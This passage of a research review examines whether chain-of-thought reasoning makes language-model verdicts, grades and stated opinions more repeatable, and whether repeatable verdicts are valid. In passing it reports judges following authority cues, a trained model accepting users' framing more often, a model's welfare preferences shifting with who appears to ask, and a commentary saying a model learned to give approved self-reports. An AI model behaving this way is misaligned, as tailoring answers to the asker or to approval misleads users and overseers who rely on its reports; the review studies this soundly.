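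Their figures give a rough limit on how much chains can vary before the benefit disappears. When GPT-4o scored one reply, the variance in its scores after a given chain was about one seventh of the variance without reasoning. Reasoning would therefore make the scores steadier overall only if the average scores from different chains had a standard deviation below about 0.095, or three quarters of a point on the nine-point scale. The limit is rough because it treats averages over many replies as if they described one typical reply.

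*Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a sampling design that could supply the missing measurement. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) draws several answers from each of several chains, with the aim of getting more varied answers from the same amount of computing. Take n chains with k answers each, and let q̂ᵢ be the share of "permissible" answers from chain i. The two terms are then estimated by

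$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{k}{k-1}\,\hat q_i(1-\hat q_i), \qquad B = S^2 - \frac{W}{k}$$

where W is the variation within chains, B is the variation between them and S² is the sample variance of the q̂ᵢ. The subtraction corrects for the fact that a small number of answers per chain makes the chains look more different than they are. The extra answers cost little, since a verdict is much shorter than the reasoning before it.

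A narrower distribution did not generally make the judges more accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the average of the distribution as the score, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Removing reasoning raised Llama's accuracy at scoring single replies from 72.7% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge loses useful uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning. However, the smaller judges usually did better with reasoning when choosing between two replies. Jayarao and colleagues found that trained reasoning also helped on a multilingual benchmark, raising the average score from 75.57 to 84.45.

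### Reasoning about questions that divide people

Reasoning could also narrow a model's view of how much people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models estimate what share of human annotators would apply a label to a text, using labels for hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training rewarded checkable answers, with ordinary models built on the same base models.

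On texts that strongly divided the annotators, the R1 models gave the better estimates in only 18% of matched comparisons. Among the ordinary models, prompted reasoning beat no reasoning in 70% of comparisons. By average error, though, the R1 models beat ordinary models without reasoning in five of the ten combinations of dataset and prompt, while doing worse than prompted reasoning in all ten. Reasoning at length is therefore not clearly worse than not reasoning.

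Ni and colleagues also read the answers for 40 texts on which R1 and DeepSeek V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 relied on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3 considered the annotators' different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on objective tasks may have caused this difference, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, a reasoning model could give steadier verdicts partly because it considers fewer points of view.

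These estimates do not measure run-to-run stability. When Ni and colleagues instead sampled ten labels per text, the share of samples with each label nearly always matched human disagreement less closely than a direct estimate did. Because they prompted for the most likely human label, a model that predicts a 60–40 split among people should give the majority label every time. A model can therefore give identical answers across runs even when it predicts disagreement.

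### A model of weighed considerations

A simple model shows how reasoning can make some answers steadier and others less steady. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose a run weighs m independent considerations. Each has a positive value if it favours "permissible" and a negative value if it favours "impermissible", with mean d and standard deviation s. The verdict follows the sign of the total. If the values follow a normal distribution, then

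$$P(\text{permissible}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,d}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The ratio d/s measures how one-sided the considerations are.

| Considerations per run | P(permissible), d/s = 0.2 | Two runs agree, d/s = 0.2 | Two runs agree, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 51% | 50% |
| 25 | 0.84 | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 96% | 50% |

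Longer reasoning makes answers more stable when the considerations mostly favour one answer, because the net support for that answer grows in proportion to m while the random variation grows only with the square root of m. If the considerations are evenly balanced, agreement stays at 50% however long the chain is. In grading, an official answer gives a judge many specific points to compare, and most of them will favour roughly the same mark. A model asked what it would want from a career may have little reason to prefer one answer over another. Kour and colleagues found notably low reliability in some models on professional and lifestyle preferences, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

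Reasoning lowers stability in this model when it brings up opposing considerations that a direct answer leaves out. Suppose a direct answer depends on one strong association and comes out "permissible" with probability 0.97. Two runs then agree 94% of the time. If a chain instead combines 25 considerations with d/s = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.69 and agreement to 57%. It would take about 350 such considerations to bring agreement back to 94%, far more than a short prompted chain could contain.

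Reasoning models often raise alternatives. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), researchers read 100 reasoning chains about how likely various conclusions were, and 90 explicitly considered alternative scenarios. This finding doesn't show that the alternatives changed the answers.

Marks and ratings need a different rule because they have more than two possible values. If a mark is the average of m independent considerations, each with standard deviation s, the mark's standard deviation between runs is s/√m, so halving it takes four times as many considerations. By this rule, the steadier marks that Lin measured for GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort would correspond to between four and five times as many independent considerations.

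However, averaging should also make opinions and personality ratings steadier, even when the considerations are balanced, so it can't explain why the ratings in Tosato and colleagues' study varied more as reasoning effort rose. A rating may instead depend on the total weight of the arguments. The rating's standard deviation would then grow as s√m, and longer chains would push ratings towards opposite ends of the scale.

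The opinion survey gives this idea mixed support. With reasoning, the average distance from neutral rose by at least 0.14 in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, but fell in four other models. Fewer refusals may explain part of the increase.

### When an early step sways the rest

The assumption that considerations are independent is probably wrong, because a model chooses each sentence in light of what it has already written. If it starts with the victim's rights, it may go on to find more arguments about rights. Let ρ be the correlation between any two considerations in the same chain. The probability becomes

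$$P(\text{permissible}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}\right)$$

Even a small correlation between considerations removes most of the gain in agreement from longer reasoning. With d/s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, two runs agree 58% of the time at 25 considerations and 60% at 100, compared with 96% at 100 when the considerations are independent. Agreement cannot exceed 61% at these values, because any number of considerations with this correlation gives no more information than ten independent ones.

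Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences were influential in their experiments, which suggests that early steps affect later ones, at least in mathematics. The effect could be stronger in moral arguments, because a failed calculation can expose a bad plan, but a one-sided opening about rights may never lead to an obvious contradiction. Reconsidering would help only if the model brought in considerations that did not depend on the opening.

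Longer chains can also go with less stable answers because difficult questions produce both. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* found that chains tended to be longer on questions where people's answers were more uncertain, with a correlation of up to 0.50. Suppose a model weighs 16 considerations on an easy question with d/s = 0.5 and 64 on a hard one with d/s = 0.1. Two runs would agree 96% of the time on the easy question and 67% on the hard one. The longer chain still helped on the hard question, where 16 considerations would have given only 55% agreement. Researchers therefore need to vary the amount of reasoning on the same question rather than compare questions that happened to get long and short chains.

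### How greedy decoding can hide a divided answer

A low temperature can make a direct answer look much steadier than it is. If a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.52, greedy decoding chooses it every time, unless small numerical differences between runs change the result. At a temperature of 1, two runs would agree about half the time.

Using different decoding settings for direct and reasoned answers can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the more likely of two answers from 0.52 to 0.80. If both direct and reasoned answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, agreement between runs rises from 50% to 68%. But if the direct answers come from greedy decoding and only the reasoned answers are sampled, agreement appears to fall from 100% to 68%.

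Lowering the temperature without setting it to zero has a milder effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their four non-reasoning models at 0.4. A model that picks one of two options 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 73% of the time at 0.4, raising agreement between two runs from 52% to 61%. Their noise floor would therefore probably be higher at a temperature of 1.

Greedy decoding also hides smaller preferences. When Wang and colleagues took each judge's most likely score for each of two replies, the scores tied in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. In these ties, the averages of the underlying score distributions identified the better reply with 72% accuracy for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

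When a model reasons, greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning, which can lead to a wrong answer. Hammoud and colleagues found problems where this happened even though most continuations from earlier points in the chain reached the right answer. Using the most common answer among the continuations improved accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 10% on another.

In Madur's study, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini ran at temperature zero with thinking on and off, so the flip rates do not show how far thinking moved each model's verdict distribution. If thinking lowers the probability of a verdict from 0.52 to 0.48, the greedy verdict reverses even though the distribution has barely changed. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is a much larger change but leaves the verdict the same. These probabilities are simplest to interpret for direct answers, because with thinking on, the greedy verdict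 depends on a single reasoning chain.

### What explains the differences between studies

| Study | Questions | Reasoning | Runs | Measure | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kour and colleagues | Opinions | Prompted | 5 | Distance between answers | Less stable in 9 of 10 models |
| Tosato and colleagues | Personality ratings | Trained | 70 or 250, in shuffled order | Standard deviation | Less stable in most cases |
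| Lin | Exam grading | Trained | 3 | Standard deviation | More stable in both models |
| Wang and colleagues | Judging replies | Prompted | 1 greedy chain | Spread of probabilities | Narrower after the chain |
| Madur | Moral dilemmas | Trained | 3 per mode | Changed majority verdicts | 1% to 9% changed |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Everyday disputes | Trained | 1 per instruction | Agreement across instructions | Slightly higher in the closest comparisons |

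The model of weighed considerations plausibly explains the contrast between grading and opinions. Official answers make the considerations in grading one-sided, while many opinion questions have strong arguments on both sides. The model also fits Madur's finding that thinking mainly changed verdicts on disputed scenarios, since a small change in the balance of reasons can reverse a close decision but not a one-sided one. The opposite results for DeepSeek R1 and V3 on judging and on personality questionnaires also suggest that the type of question matters.

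Other differences may come from the study designs. For example, the opinion survey prompted models for short chains of reasoning, Tosato and colleagues shuffled the questions, and Lin used a small sample. The last three studies in the table did not compare run-to-run stability with and without reasoning.

None of the studies measured d/s or ρ, and the model could fit almost any result with suitable values for them. It is therefore less useful for explaining existing results than for making predictions that a new experiment could prove wrong.

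### An experiment that could decide

The experiment would run one fixed version of a model at several levels of reasoning effort. An open-weight model would be best, because the researchers could keep the temperature the same at every level and read its chains of thought. They would sort the questions in advance by whether a reference answer exists and by how much people disagree about the answer.

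| Questions | Example | Predicted change in agreement as effort rises |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, people agree | Marking a one-word answer | Stays near 100% |
| Reference answer, people disagree | Marking a long proof against a model solution | Rises |
| No reference answer, people agree | Whether to return a lost wallet | Stays high, or dips if chains raise objections |
| No reference answer, people disagree | The footbridge dilemma | Stays low, or falls |

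One starting point for the sorting is Ni and colleagues' high-disagreement set, which includes only texts where at least two annotators rejected the majority label and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. But with five annotators, a 60–40 split has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Fifty annotators would reduce that to 7. Sorting by the model's own direct answers would be cheaper, but questions that looked unstable by chance would seem more stable on the next test.

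Human disagreement is only a substitute for d/s, since a model can lean strongly toward one answer to a question that divides people. The researchers should therefore also report results grouped by each question's verdict distribution, using one set of direct runs to sort the questions and a separate set to measure stability.

With 100 questions in each group, four effort levels and 30 runs per question at each level, the experiment would need 48,000 calls. If most questions had verdicts split about 80–20, random variation between runs would add a standard error of about 1 percentage point to a group's average agreement at each effort level. The effect of effort could vary much more from question to question, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling the questions. All verdicts would need the same two-option format, because a difference in the number of possible answers could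 look like a difference in stability.

Drawing ten verdicts from each chain would separate the variance between chains from the variance within them. The researchers could also stop some chains after the first few sentences and finish each one 30 times. If continuations from the same opening agreed much more often than fresh runs, the opening would be influencing the rest of the chain. If agreement on those questions stopped rising with effort, that would support the correlated version of the model.

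If agreement instead rose equally in all four groups, the earlier results on opinions would more likely be due to short prompts, question order or temperature. If it fell in all four, the model would be wrong about grading, and Lin's result would need another explanation. The most informative outcome would be for agreement to rise on questions with a reference answer and fall on disputed questions without one, because one model would then have shown both effects under the same conditions.

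## Whether repeatable verdicts are sound verdicts

Even if longer reasoning makes verdicts more repeatable, the verdicts could still be wrong. A verdict is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, such as the quality of an essay, and a model can err in the same direction on every run.

Yagubyan points out that if a judge's verdicts change between runs, a leaderboard built from one verdict per comparison can change even when the answers being judged stay the same. Random variation also limits validity. In classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, a single run's correlation with an outside standard cannot exceed √r, where r is the correlation between two runs of the judge. If two runs correlate at 0.5, a single run can correlate with the standard at 0.71 at most.

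Repeatable verdicts can still reflect a consistent bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of model judges, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across runs. But it favored the answer in one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons, where an unbiased judge would be near 50%.

Adding a bias can make a judge's verdicts more repeatable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-coder, asked repeatedly which of two pieces of code was better, gave unstable verdicts under the plain prompt. Its verdicts became much more repeatable when the prompt contained cues such as an appeal to authority. According to the paper, the model probably stopped assessing the code and followed the cue.

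### Random error and bias

Suppose an essay deserves a mark of t. A judge's mark on one run is t + b + e, where b is the judge's bias, which is the same on every run, and e is a random error with standard deviation σ. If the judge grades the essay n times and averages the marks, the expected squared error is

$$E\big[(\bar{y}_n - t)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term. The table compares an unbiased but erratic judge with a steady one that marks everything 8 points too low. Each figure is the judge's typical error, in points.

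| Runs averaged | No bias, σ = 6 | 8 marks too low, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Someone who checked only repeatability would choose the second judge, although the first is more accurate even on a single run.

With yes-or-no verdicts, voting can make a bias worse, because it favours the model's usual verdict even when that verdict is wrong.

Measuring a model's bias usually requires knowing the correct answer, and contested moral questions have no agreed answer. Some biases can still be detected without one, for example by swapping the order of the options and checking whether the verdict changes.

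### An audit of essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve models from four providers with methods that exam boards use to check human markers. All twelve graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven also graded 1,400 English school essays. Each model graded each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, though the only timestamp for that plan comes from the author's own records.

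The ENEM scale runs from 0 to 1,000. Every judge graded every Portuguese essay repeatedly, so Sunkavalli could divide the variation in marks by source.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| How severe each judge is overall | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs of the same judge | 7.8% |
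| Judges' different severity by topic | 1.0% |

Run-to-run noise was only about a fifth of the variation that came from the judges. By these figures, one judge's mark on one run would typically be 98 points from the average of a large panel of similar judges. Averaging unlimited runs of that judge would only reduce the distance to 88 points, while averaging one run from each of three different judges would reduce it to about 57. A large panel would still keep any bias its members share, and these twelve judges averaged nearly 90 points below the human scores.

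The judges' biases varied widely. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference in severity. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained humans differed by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. Some of that larger gap is expected, because the extremes of eleven judges would normally be further apart than two people.

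Sunkavalli measured each judge's consistency with a dependability coefficient:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

Here k is the number of runs averaged, and the two variances measure differences between essays and differences between runs. Nine judges reached Sunkavalli's target of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. The formula does not include a judge's severity, so marking every essay 189 points too low does not lower a judge's result.

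Lowering the temperature had the same limitation. Sampling at 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of a judge's run-to-run variation, but changed average severity by no more than 9 points.

The judges gave repeatable scores but did not reach human accuracy. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge agreed less closely with a trained human's marks than a second trained human did. Some of the weak agreement on the Portuguese essays may come from the human scores, which online correction platforms supplied without details of who marked each essay. Noise in the judges explains little of that weak agreement, because with three runs averaged, the √r limit would allow a correlation of about 0.98.

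The effect on students could be severe. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays in the sample would have passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected Nova Lite's scores for its average bias, estimated from 100 essays with human scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the constant part of the bias but not Nova Lite's disagreements with the human scores on particular essays.

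The judges could write at most 100 tokens, too few to explain their reasoning before giving a mark. The audit therefore shows that direct grading can be both repeatable and biased, but it does not show whether reasoning would reduce the bias.

### A steadier judge that agreed less with people

In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more repeatable of two judge models was also the less accurate. GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the two judges, both small enough to run locally, scored each answer three times.

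| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Random error was negligible for both judges, with an average standard deviation below half a point, so more runs would not have helped. The confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The difference in distance is much clearer and comes largely from Llama's higher scores, which a fixed correction could reduce.

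Ranking judges by consistency can put the worse one first, as it does here, but two judges are too few to show that consistency and accuracy generally diverge. Llama and Qwen both correlated weakly with human judgments on the writing questions (0.156 and 0.132), which are the hardest of the five types to check against an answer key. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.506 for Qwen and only 0.026 for Llama.

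### What a reliability coefficient describes

The intraclass correlation falls when the answers are similar in quality, and other reliability coefficients share this weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu assembled the answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. The analysis covers the 180 answers for which Haiku returned ten usable verdicts.

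KR-20, a coefficient that psychologists use for tests with right-or-wrong items, measures how far the items agree in separating strong answers from weak ones. It needs only one run and no answer key:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

K is the number of checklist points, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. In the answer key, each point was present in about 55% of answers, so the sum is about 2.47. With s² at about 4.67, the coefficient is 0.52.

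The coefficient was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key. A grader that never made a mistake would therefore have looked just as unreliable as Haiku, which was wrong on 4.7% of points. The close match is partly luck, because Haiku's errors tended to fall on the same answers, which raised the coefficient. Scattered errors at the same rates would have given about 0.47.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The dependability coefficient in Sunkavalli's audit has the same weakness, since it also depends on how much the essays vary. For one run, the coefficient is 0.88 with the audit's pooled variances, but it would be 0.65 if the essays varied half as much and the judge stayed equally noisy.

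Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the answer key, and reporting the judge's two error rates separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so nearly all its errors were false acceptances. When there is no answer key, Zhu proposes rewording the grading instructions and measuring how much the verdicts change.

### A model trained on its own moral arguments

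De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) come closest to a direct test on moral questions in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 E4B, to argue well, hoping it would also judge well.

The training material was 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. In each, a logic program had confirmed that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Given a dilemma and an assigned ethical theory, the model wrote eight arguments based on that theory. It then compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference depended on the order. Training rewarded the arguments that won and used no human verdicts.

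| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. But it also became more willing to accept the premises in a user's message, and it still tended to side with whoever was telling the story. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

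They did not test that explanation directly, but another result fits it. Showing the original model four worked examples, with no training, reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The same examples lowered the share of cases in which the model sided with the narrator to 26.8%, so a more decisive model is not necessarily more compliant in every way.

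The table measures consistency when the options swap places, not run-to-run stability. The researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so better repeatability alone could explain the whole improvement, as it could in Jayarao and colleagues' tests of model judges.

The size of the drop in validity is less certain. The model scored its own acceptance of users' framing. When a larger Gemma model scored the replies, acceptance also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, but the larger model flagged 54.3% of the original replies, compared with 5.2% when the small model scored them. The fable test has an answer key, and its 3.1-point drop is statistically significant, but choosing a fable's moral may depend as much on reading comprehension as on moral judgment. The study also used only one small model, with one training run for each version of the method.

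The gain in consistency did not extend to every task. When the trained model judged arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

### Imposing one ethical theory

Another way to make moral verdicts more uniform would be to have the model apply a single ethical theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios. The models reasoned in set steps or in free form, and could draw on any theory or had to use only one. The table gives average accuracy.

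| | Any theory | One theory imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free form | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Imposing a single moral theory lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points when models reasoned in set steps, but made almost no difference when they reasoned in free form. The scores for imposed theories are averages over five theories, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, so one well-chosen theory might have done better. The experiment did not measure whether imposing a theory made verdicts more repeatable.

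"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in three public benchmarks, which came mostly from crowd workers. That agreement is better evidence of a sound verdict on some questions than on others. One benchmark compares a father who protects his children by installing security cameras with a father who installs an electric fence that shocks a child. Few people would dispute the label, and in a pilot all six models matched every label in that benchmark. Another benchmark uses a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good" and labels declining to be a friend's bridesmaid as neutral. A model that answers "bad" gets no credit, although many people might agree with it. The six models matched about 31% of the labels in this second benchmark, compared with 20% for random guessing.

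The scoring can also favor decisive answers. In the pilot, hedged verdicts such as "morally questionable" counted as errors because the scoring program could not match them to a label. A prompt that led a model to hedge more often could therefore lower its accuracy even if its underlying judgment stayed the same.

An ethical theory is useful partly because it sometimes contradicts common opinion. A model that applies Kant's ethics correctly should reject some verdicts that most crowd workers accept, and this measure, which treats disagreement as error, would count each rejection as a mistake. The 7.4-point drop is therefore good evidence that imposing a theory moved verdicts away from ordinary opinion, but much weaker evidence that it made them morally worse.

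Whether a model chose to keep to one theory also had little connection with accuracy. In a larger experiment with three models, chains of reasoning that relied mainly on the same theory throughout matched the labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for chains that switched at every step. The consistent chains matched the labels more often in GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5, but less often in Llama 3.3.

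### What repeatability is worth without validity

Repeatable verdicts have some value even when nobody can show they are valid, partly because they are fairer. If a judge marks every essay 50 points too low, equally good essays still get equal marks, and a prize still goes to the right student. An erratic judge would give equally good essays different marks by chance. Similarly, two people who describe the same moral problem in the same words have some claim to the same advice.

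This argument works only if the bias is the same for everyone. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges' reactions to particular essays contributed nearly as much variation as their overall severity, and those reactions persisted across runs. A student whose essay a judge undervalues will get a low mark every time, so regrading by the same judge won't help, though it can correct an unlucky mark from an erratic one. Identical wording is also rare outside experiments, and verdicts on the Reddit disputes could change with the point of view.

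A repeatable judge is also useful for detecting change, because a constant bias cancels out when someone compares its earlier and later marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched versions between two years could mistake this difference for a sharp decline in its pupils' writing. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five model changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would take about 100 essays.

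Such a check can show that a judge has changed, but determining which version is better requires human scores. The newer Sonnet agreed with the human scores less than its predecessor did (weighted kappa of 0.25 versus 0.36).

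## What stability shows about the views a model reports

People also repeat questions to learn about the model itself. Inconsistent answers are a better reason to doubt that a model holds a view than consistent answers are to conclude that it does. For example, o1-mini says yes to pushing the man off the footbridge in one conversation and no in the next, which is a reason to doubt that either answer expresses a view it holds. It says yes to pulling the lever in 99% of conversations, but this is weaker support for concluding that it holds a view on that question.

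### The argument from repetition

The argument for doubting the views a model reports starts from the premise that a sincere report requires a view to report. If a model confidently gives opposite verdicts on identical questions, no single verdict reveals a settled view. Repeating the question is one of the few checks available when there is no answer key, so a user should not take one verdict as the model's view without some evidence that it repeats.

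The second premise is about evidence, and a model could have a settled view but express it unreliably. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, make this point about statements such as "I can feel pain". They propose sampling the same prompt several times, and hold that contradictory answers would undermine the statements' value as evidence. A parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain, though its words are no guide to whether it does.

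Perez and Long allow that a model may take on different personas in different contexts, so that contradictory reports could each be true in its own context. They have different prompts in mind, but a reasoning model's long chain of reasoning is also part of the context by the time it writes its verdict. Two runs on one prompt might therefore end in sincere reports of two different, short-lived views. Even then, the user could not predict from either report what the model would conclude on a later run.

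The third premise applies more to ordinary users than to researchers, who can also read a model's internal activations or compare differently trained versions of it. A user of a commercial service can do little more than repeat or rephrase the question and watch what the model does.

### Standards for attributing a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. With people, researchers can infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain more likely. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, using a probe, which is a separate model that reads the language model's activations.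 They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the beliefs that the probe decodes are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs are logically consistent, and they survive rephrasing.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the representation to produce its output, so altering the representation changes the output in the expected way.

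The list does not include agreement between runs. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time separately and leave open whether a belief in a language model requires it. They consider changes during training and within a conversation, but variation between runs is neither. Each fresh conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the last, so two runs are more like two samples from one state of mind than one person's answers on two different days.

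Probes could help explain split verdicts. Before the model writes anything, its activations on an identical prompt are the same on every run, apart from rounding, so a probe applied then would give the same reading each time, even if the model's verdicts divide 60–40. A probe applied at the end of the chain of thought might give different readings across runs. Comparing the two would help show whether the model starts with a leaning that chance then obscures, or forms one only as it writes.

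Such a test would need a trustworthy probe, and researchers cannot check a probe's accuracy on contested questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" as an example of a claim too disputed to use. Checking a probe on settled facts can also be misleading. In earlier work, they examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that had learned some feature of true sentences other than their truth would be no guide to a model's moral views.

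Ordinary users can test a model's coherence without a probe, and coherence is a stricter test than repetition. A model that endorses an action should also reject the claim that the action is wrong. The models in Huang's study failed a similar test when their ratings of a dilemma changed with the direction of the rating scale.

### Repeated interviews about preferences and experience

Developers have begun to ask models repeatedly about their own preferences. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its models to choose between two situations. In one, the company made a change that Mythos Preview had suggested for its own welfare, such as giving it input into its training. In the other, the model helped a user or refused a harmful request. Anthropic gave each model each choice 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options.

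Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer 8% of the time. The rate was under 24% for every model, and the newer models were the most consistent. For comparison, answers picked at random would differ from the majority about 43% of the time over 30 repeats. The 8% includes any effect of changes in wording and order, so Mythos Preview would probably change its answer less often if the prompt were identical each time.

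Even so, the preferences depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. When the question was neutral, Mythos Preview chose the welfare change over saving a user several hours 59% of the time. Adding that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team raised this to 83% in one passage of the card and 91% in another. The figures for two other models suggest that 83% is correct, and that 91% belongs to a version with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their welfare. Either way, the share rose by at least 24 percentage points, although the added remark gave no information about the options.

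Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, held 259 interviews with two earlier snapshots of the same model and ran automated tests. The model said it was uncertain whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified yes when the interviewer pressed. Its reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. Repeating the questions would not have revealed this weakness, because repetition tests only what a model says, and a preference should also affect what the model does.

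Consistency in one kind of report may not carry over to another. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, though only for certain models and more clearly in some conditions than others. The same models also answered a wellbeing questionnaire, with items on autonomy and purpose in life, but their answers were generally inconsistent across prompts with the same meaning.

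### What else could produce agreement

A model can repeat an answer because its training rewarded that answer. According to an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 5*, the model's answers were almost perfectly stable on whether it deserves moral consideration. It expressed high uncertainty in every automated interview. Anthropic traced instances of this kind of hedging to the training examples that most influenced them, and often found material about the model's character, especially about uncertainty over consciousness. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, also describes the model's moral status as uncertain.

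Anthropic thinks the hedging is appropriate because the model probably cannot inspect its own states reliably. It also argues that the answers vary too much to be only a memorised script, though it calls the model's attraction to the subject excessive and sometimes performative. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on a later system card, is more sceptical and concludes that Claude Opus 4.7 apparently "learned to give approved answers on self-reports".

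Training can also replace one answer with its opposite. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim consciousness and feelings. Even if the fine-tuned model claimed to be conscious in every run, that would be poor evidence that it was, because the researchers had trained it to say so.

Learning an answer in training does not always disqualify it, since people also learn their moral views from others. *Looking Inward* (2024) requires a report to rest on knowledge of the model's internal states, not only on what its training data implies. That requirement is sensible for "I am in pain", but "Torture is wrong" does not describe an internal state, and a model that learned it from books might still apply it consistently to new cases. Trained answers can also affect a model's other opinions. After its fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's opinions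 shifted on subjects that the training data had not covered, which recitation alone would not explain.

Agreement between runs cannot show whether a model holds a view or is repeating a script, because both produce agreement. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how little ten runs help to distinguish the two.

| What lies behind the answers | Usual verdict's share of runs | Chance that ten runs agree |
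|---|---|---|
| A trained script | 99% | 90% |
| A settled view, imperfectly expressed | 95% | 60% |
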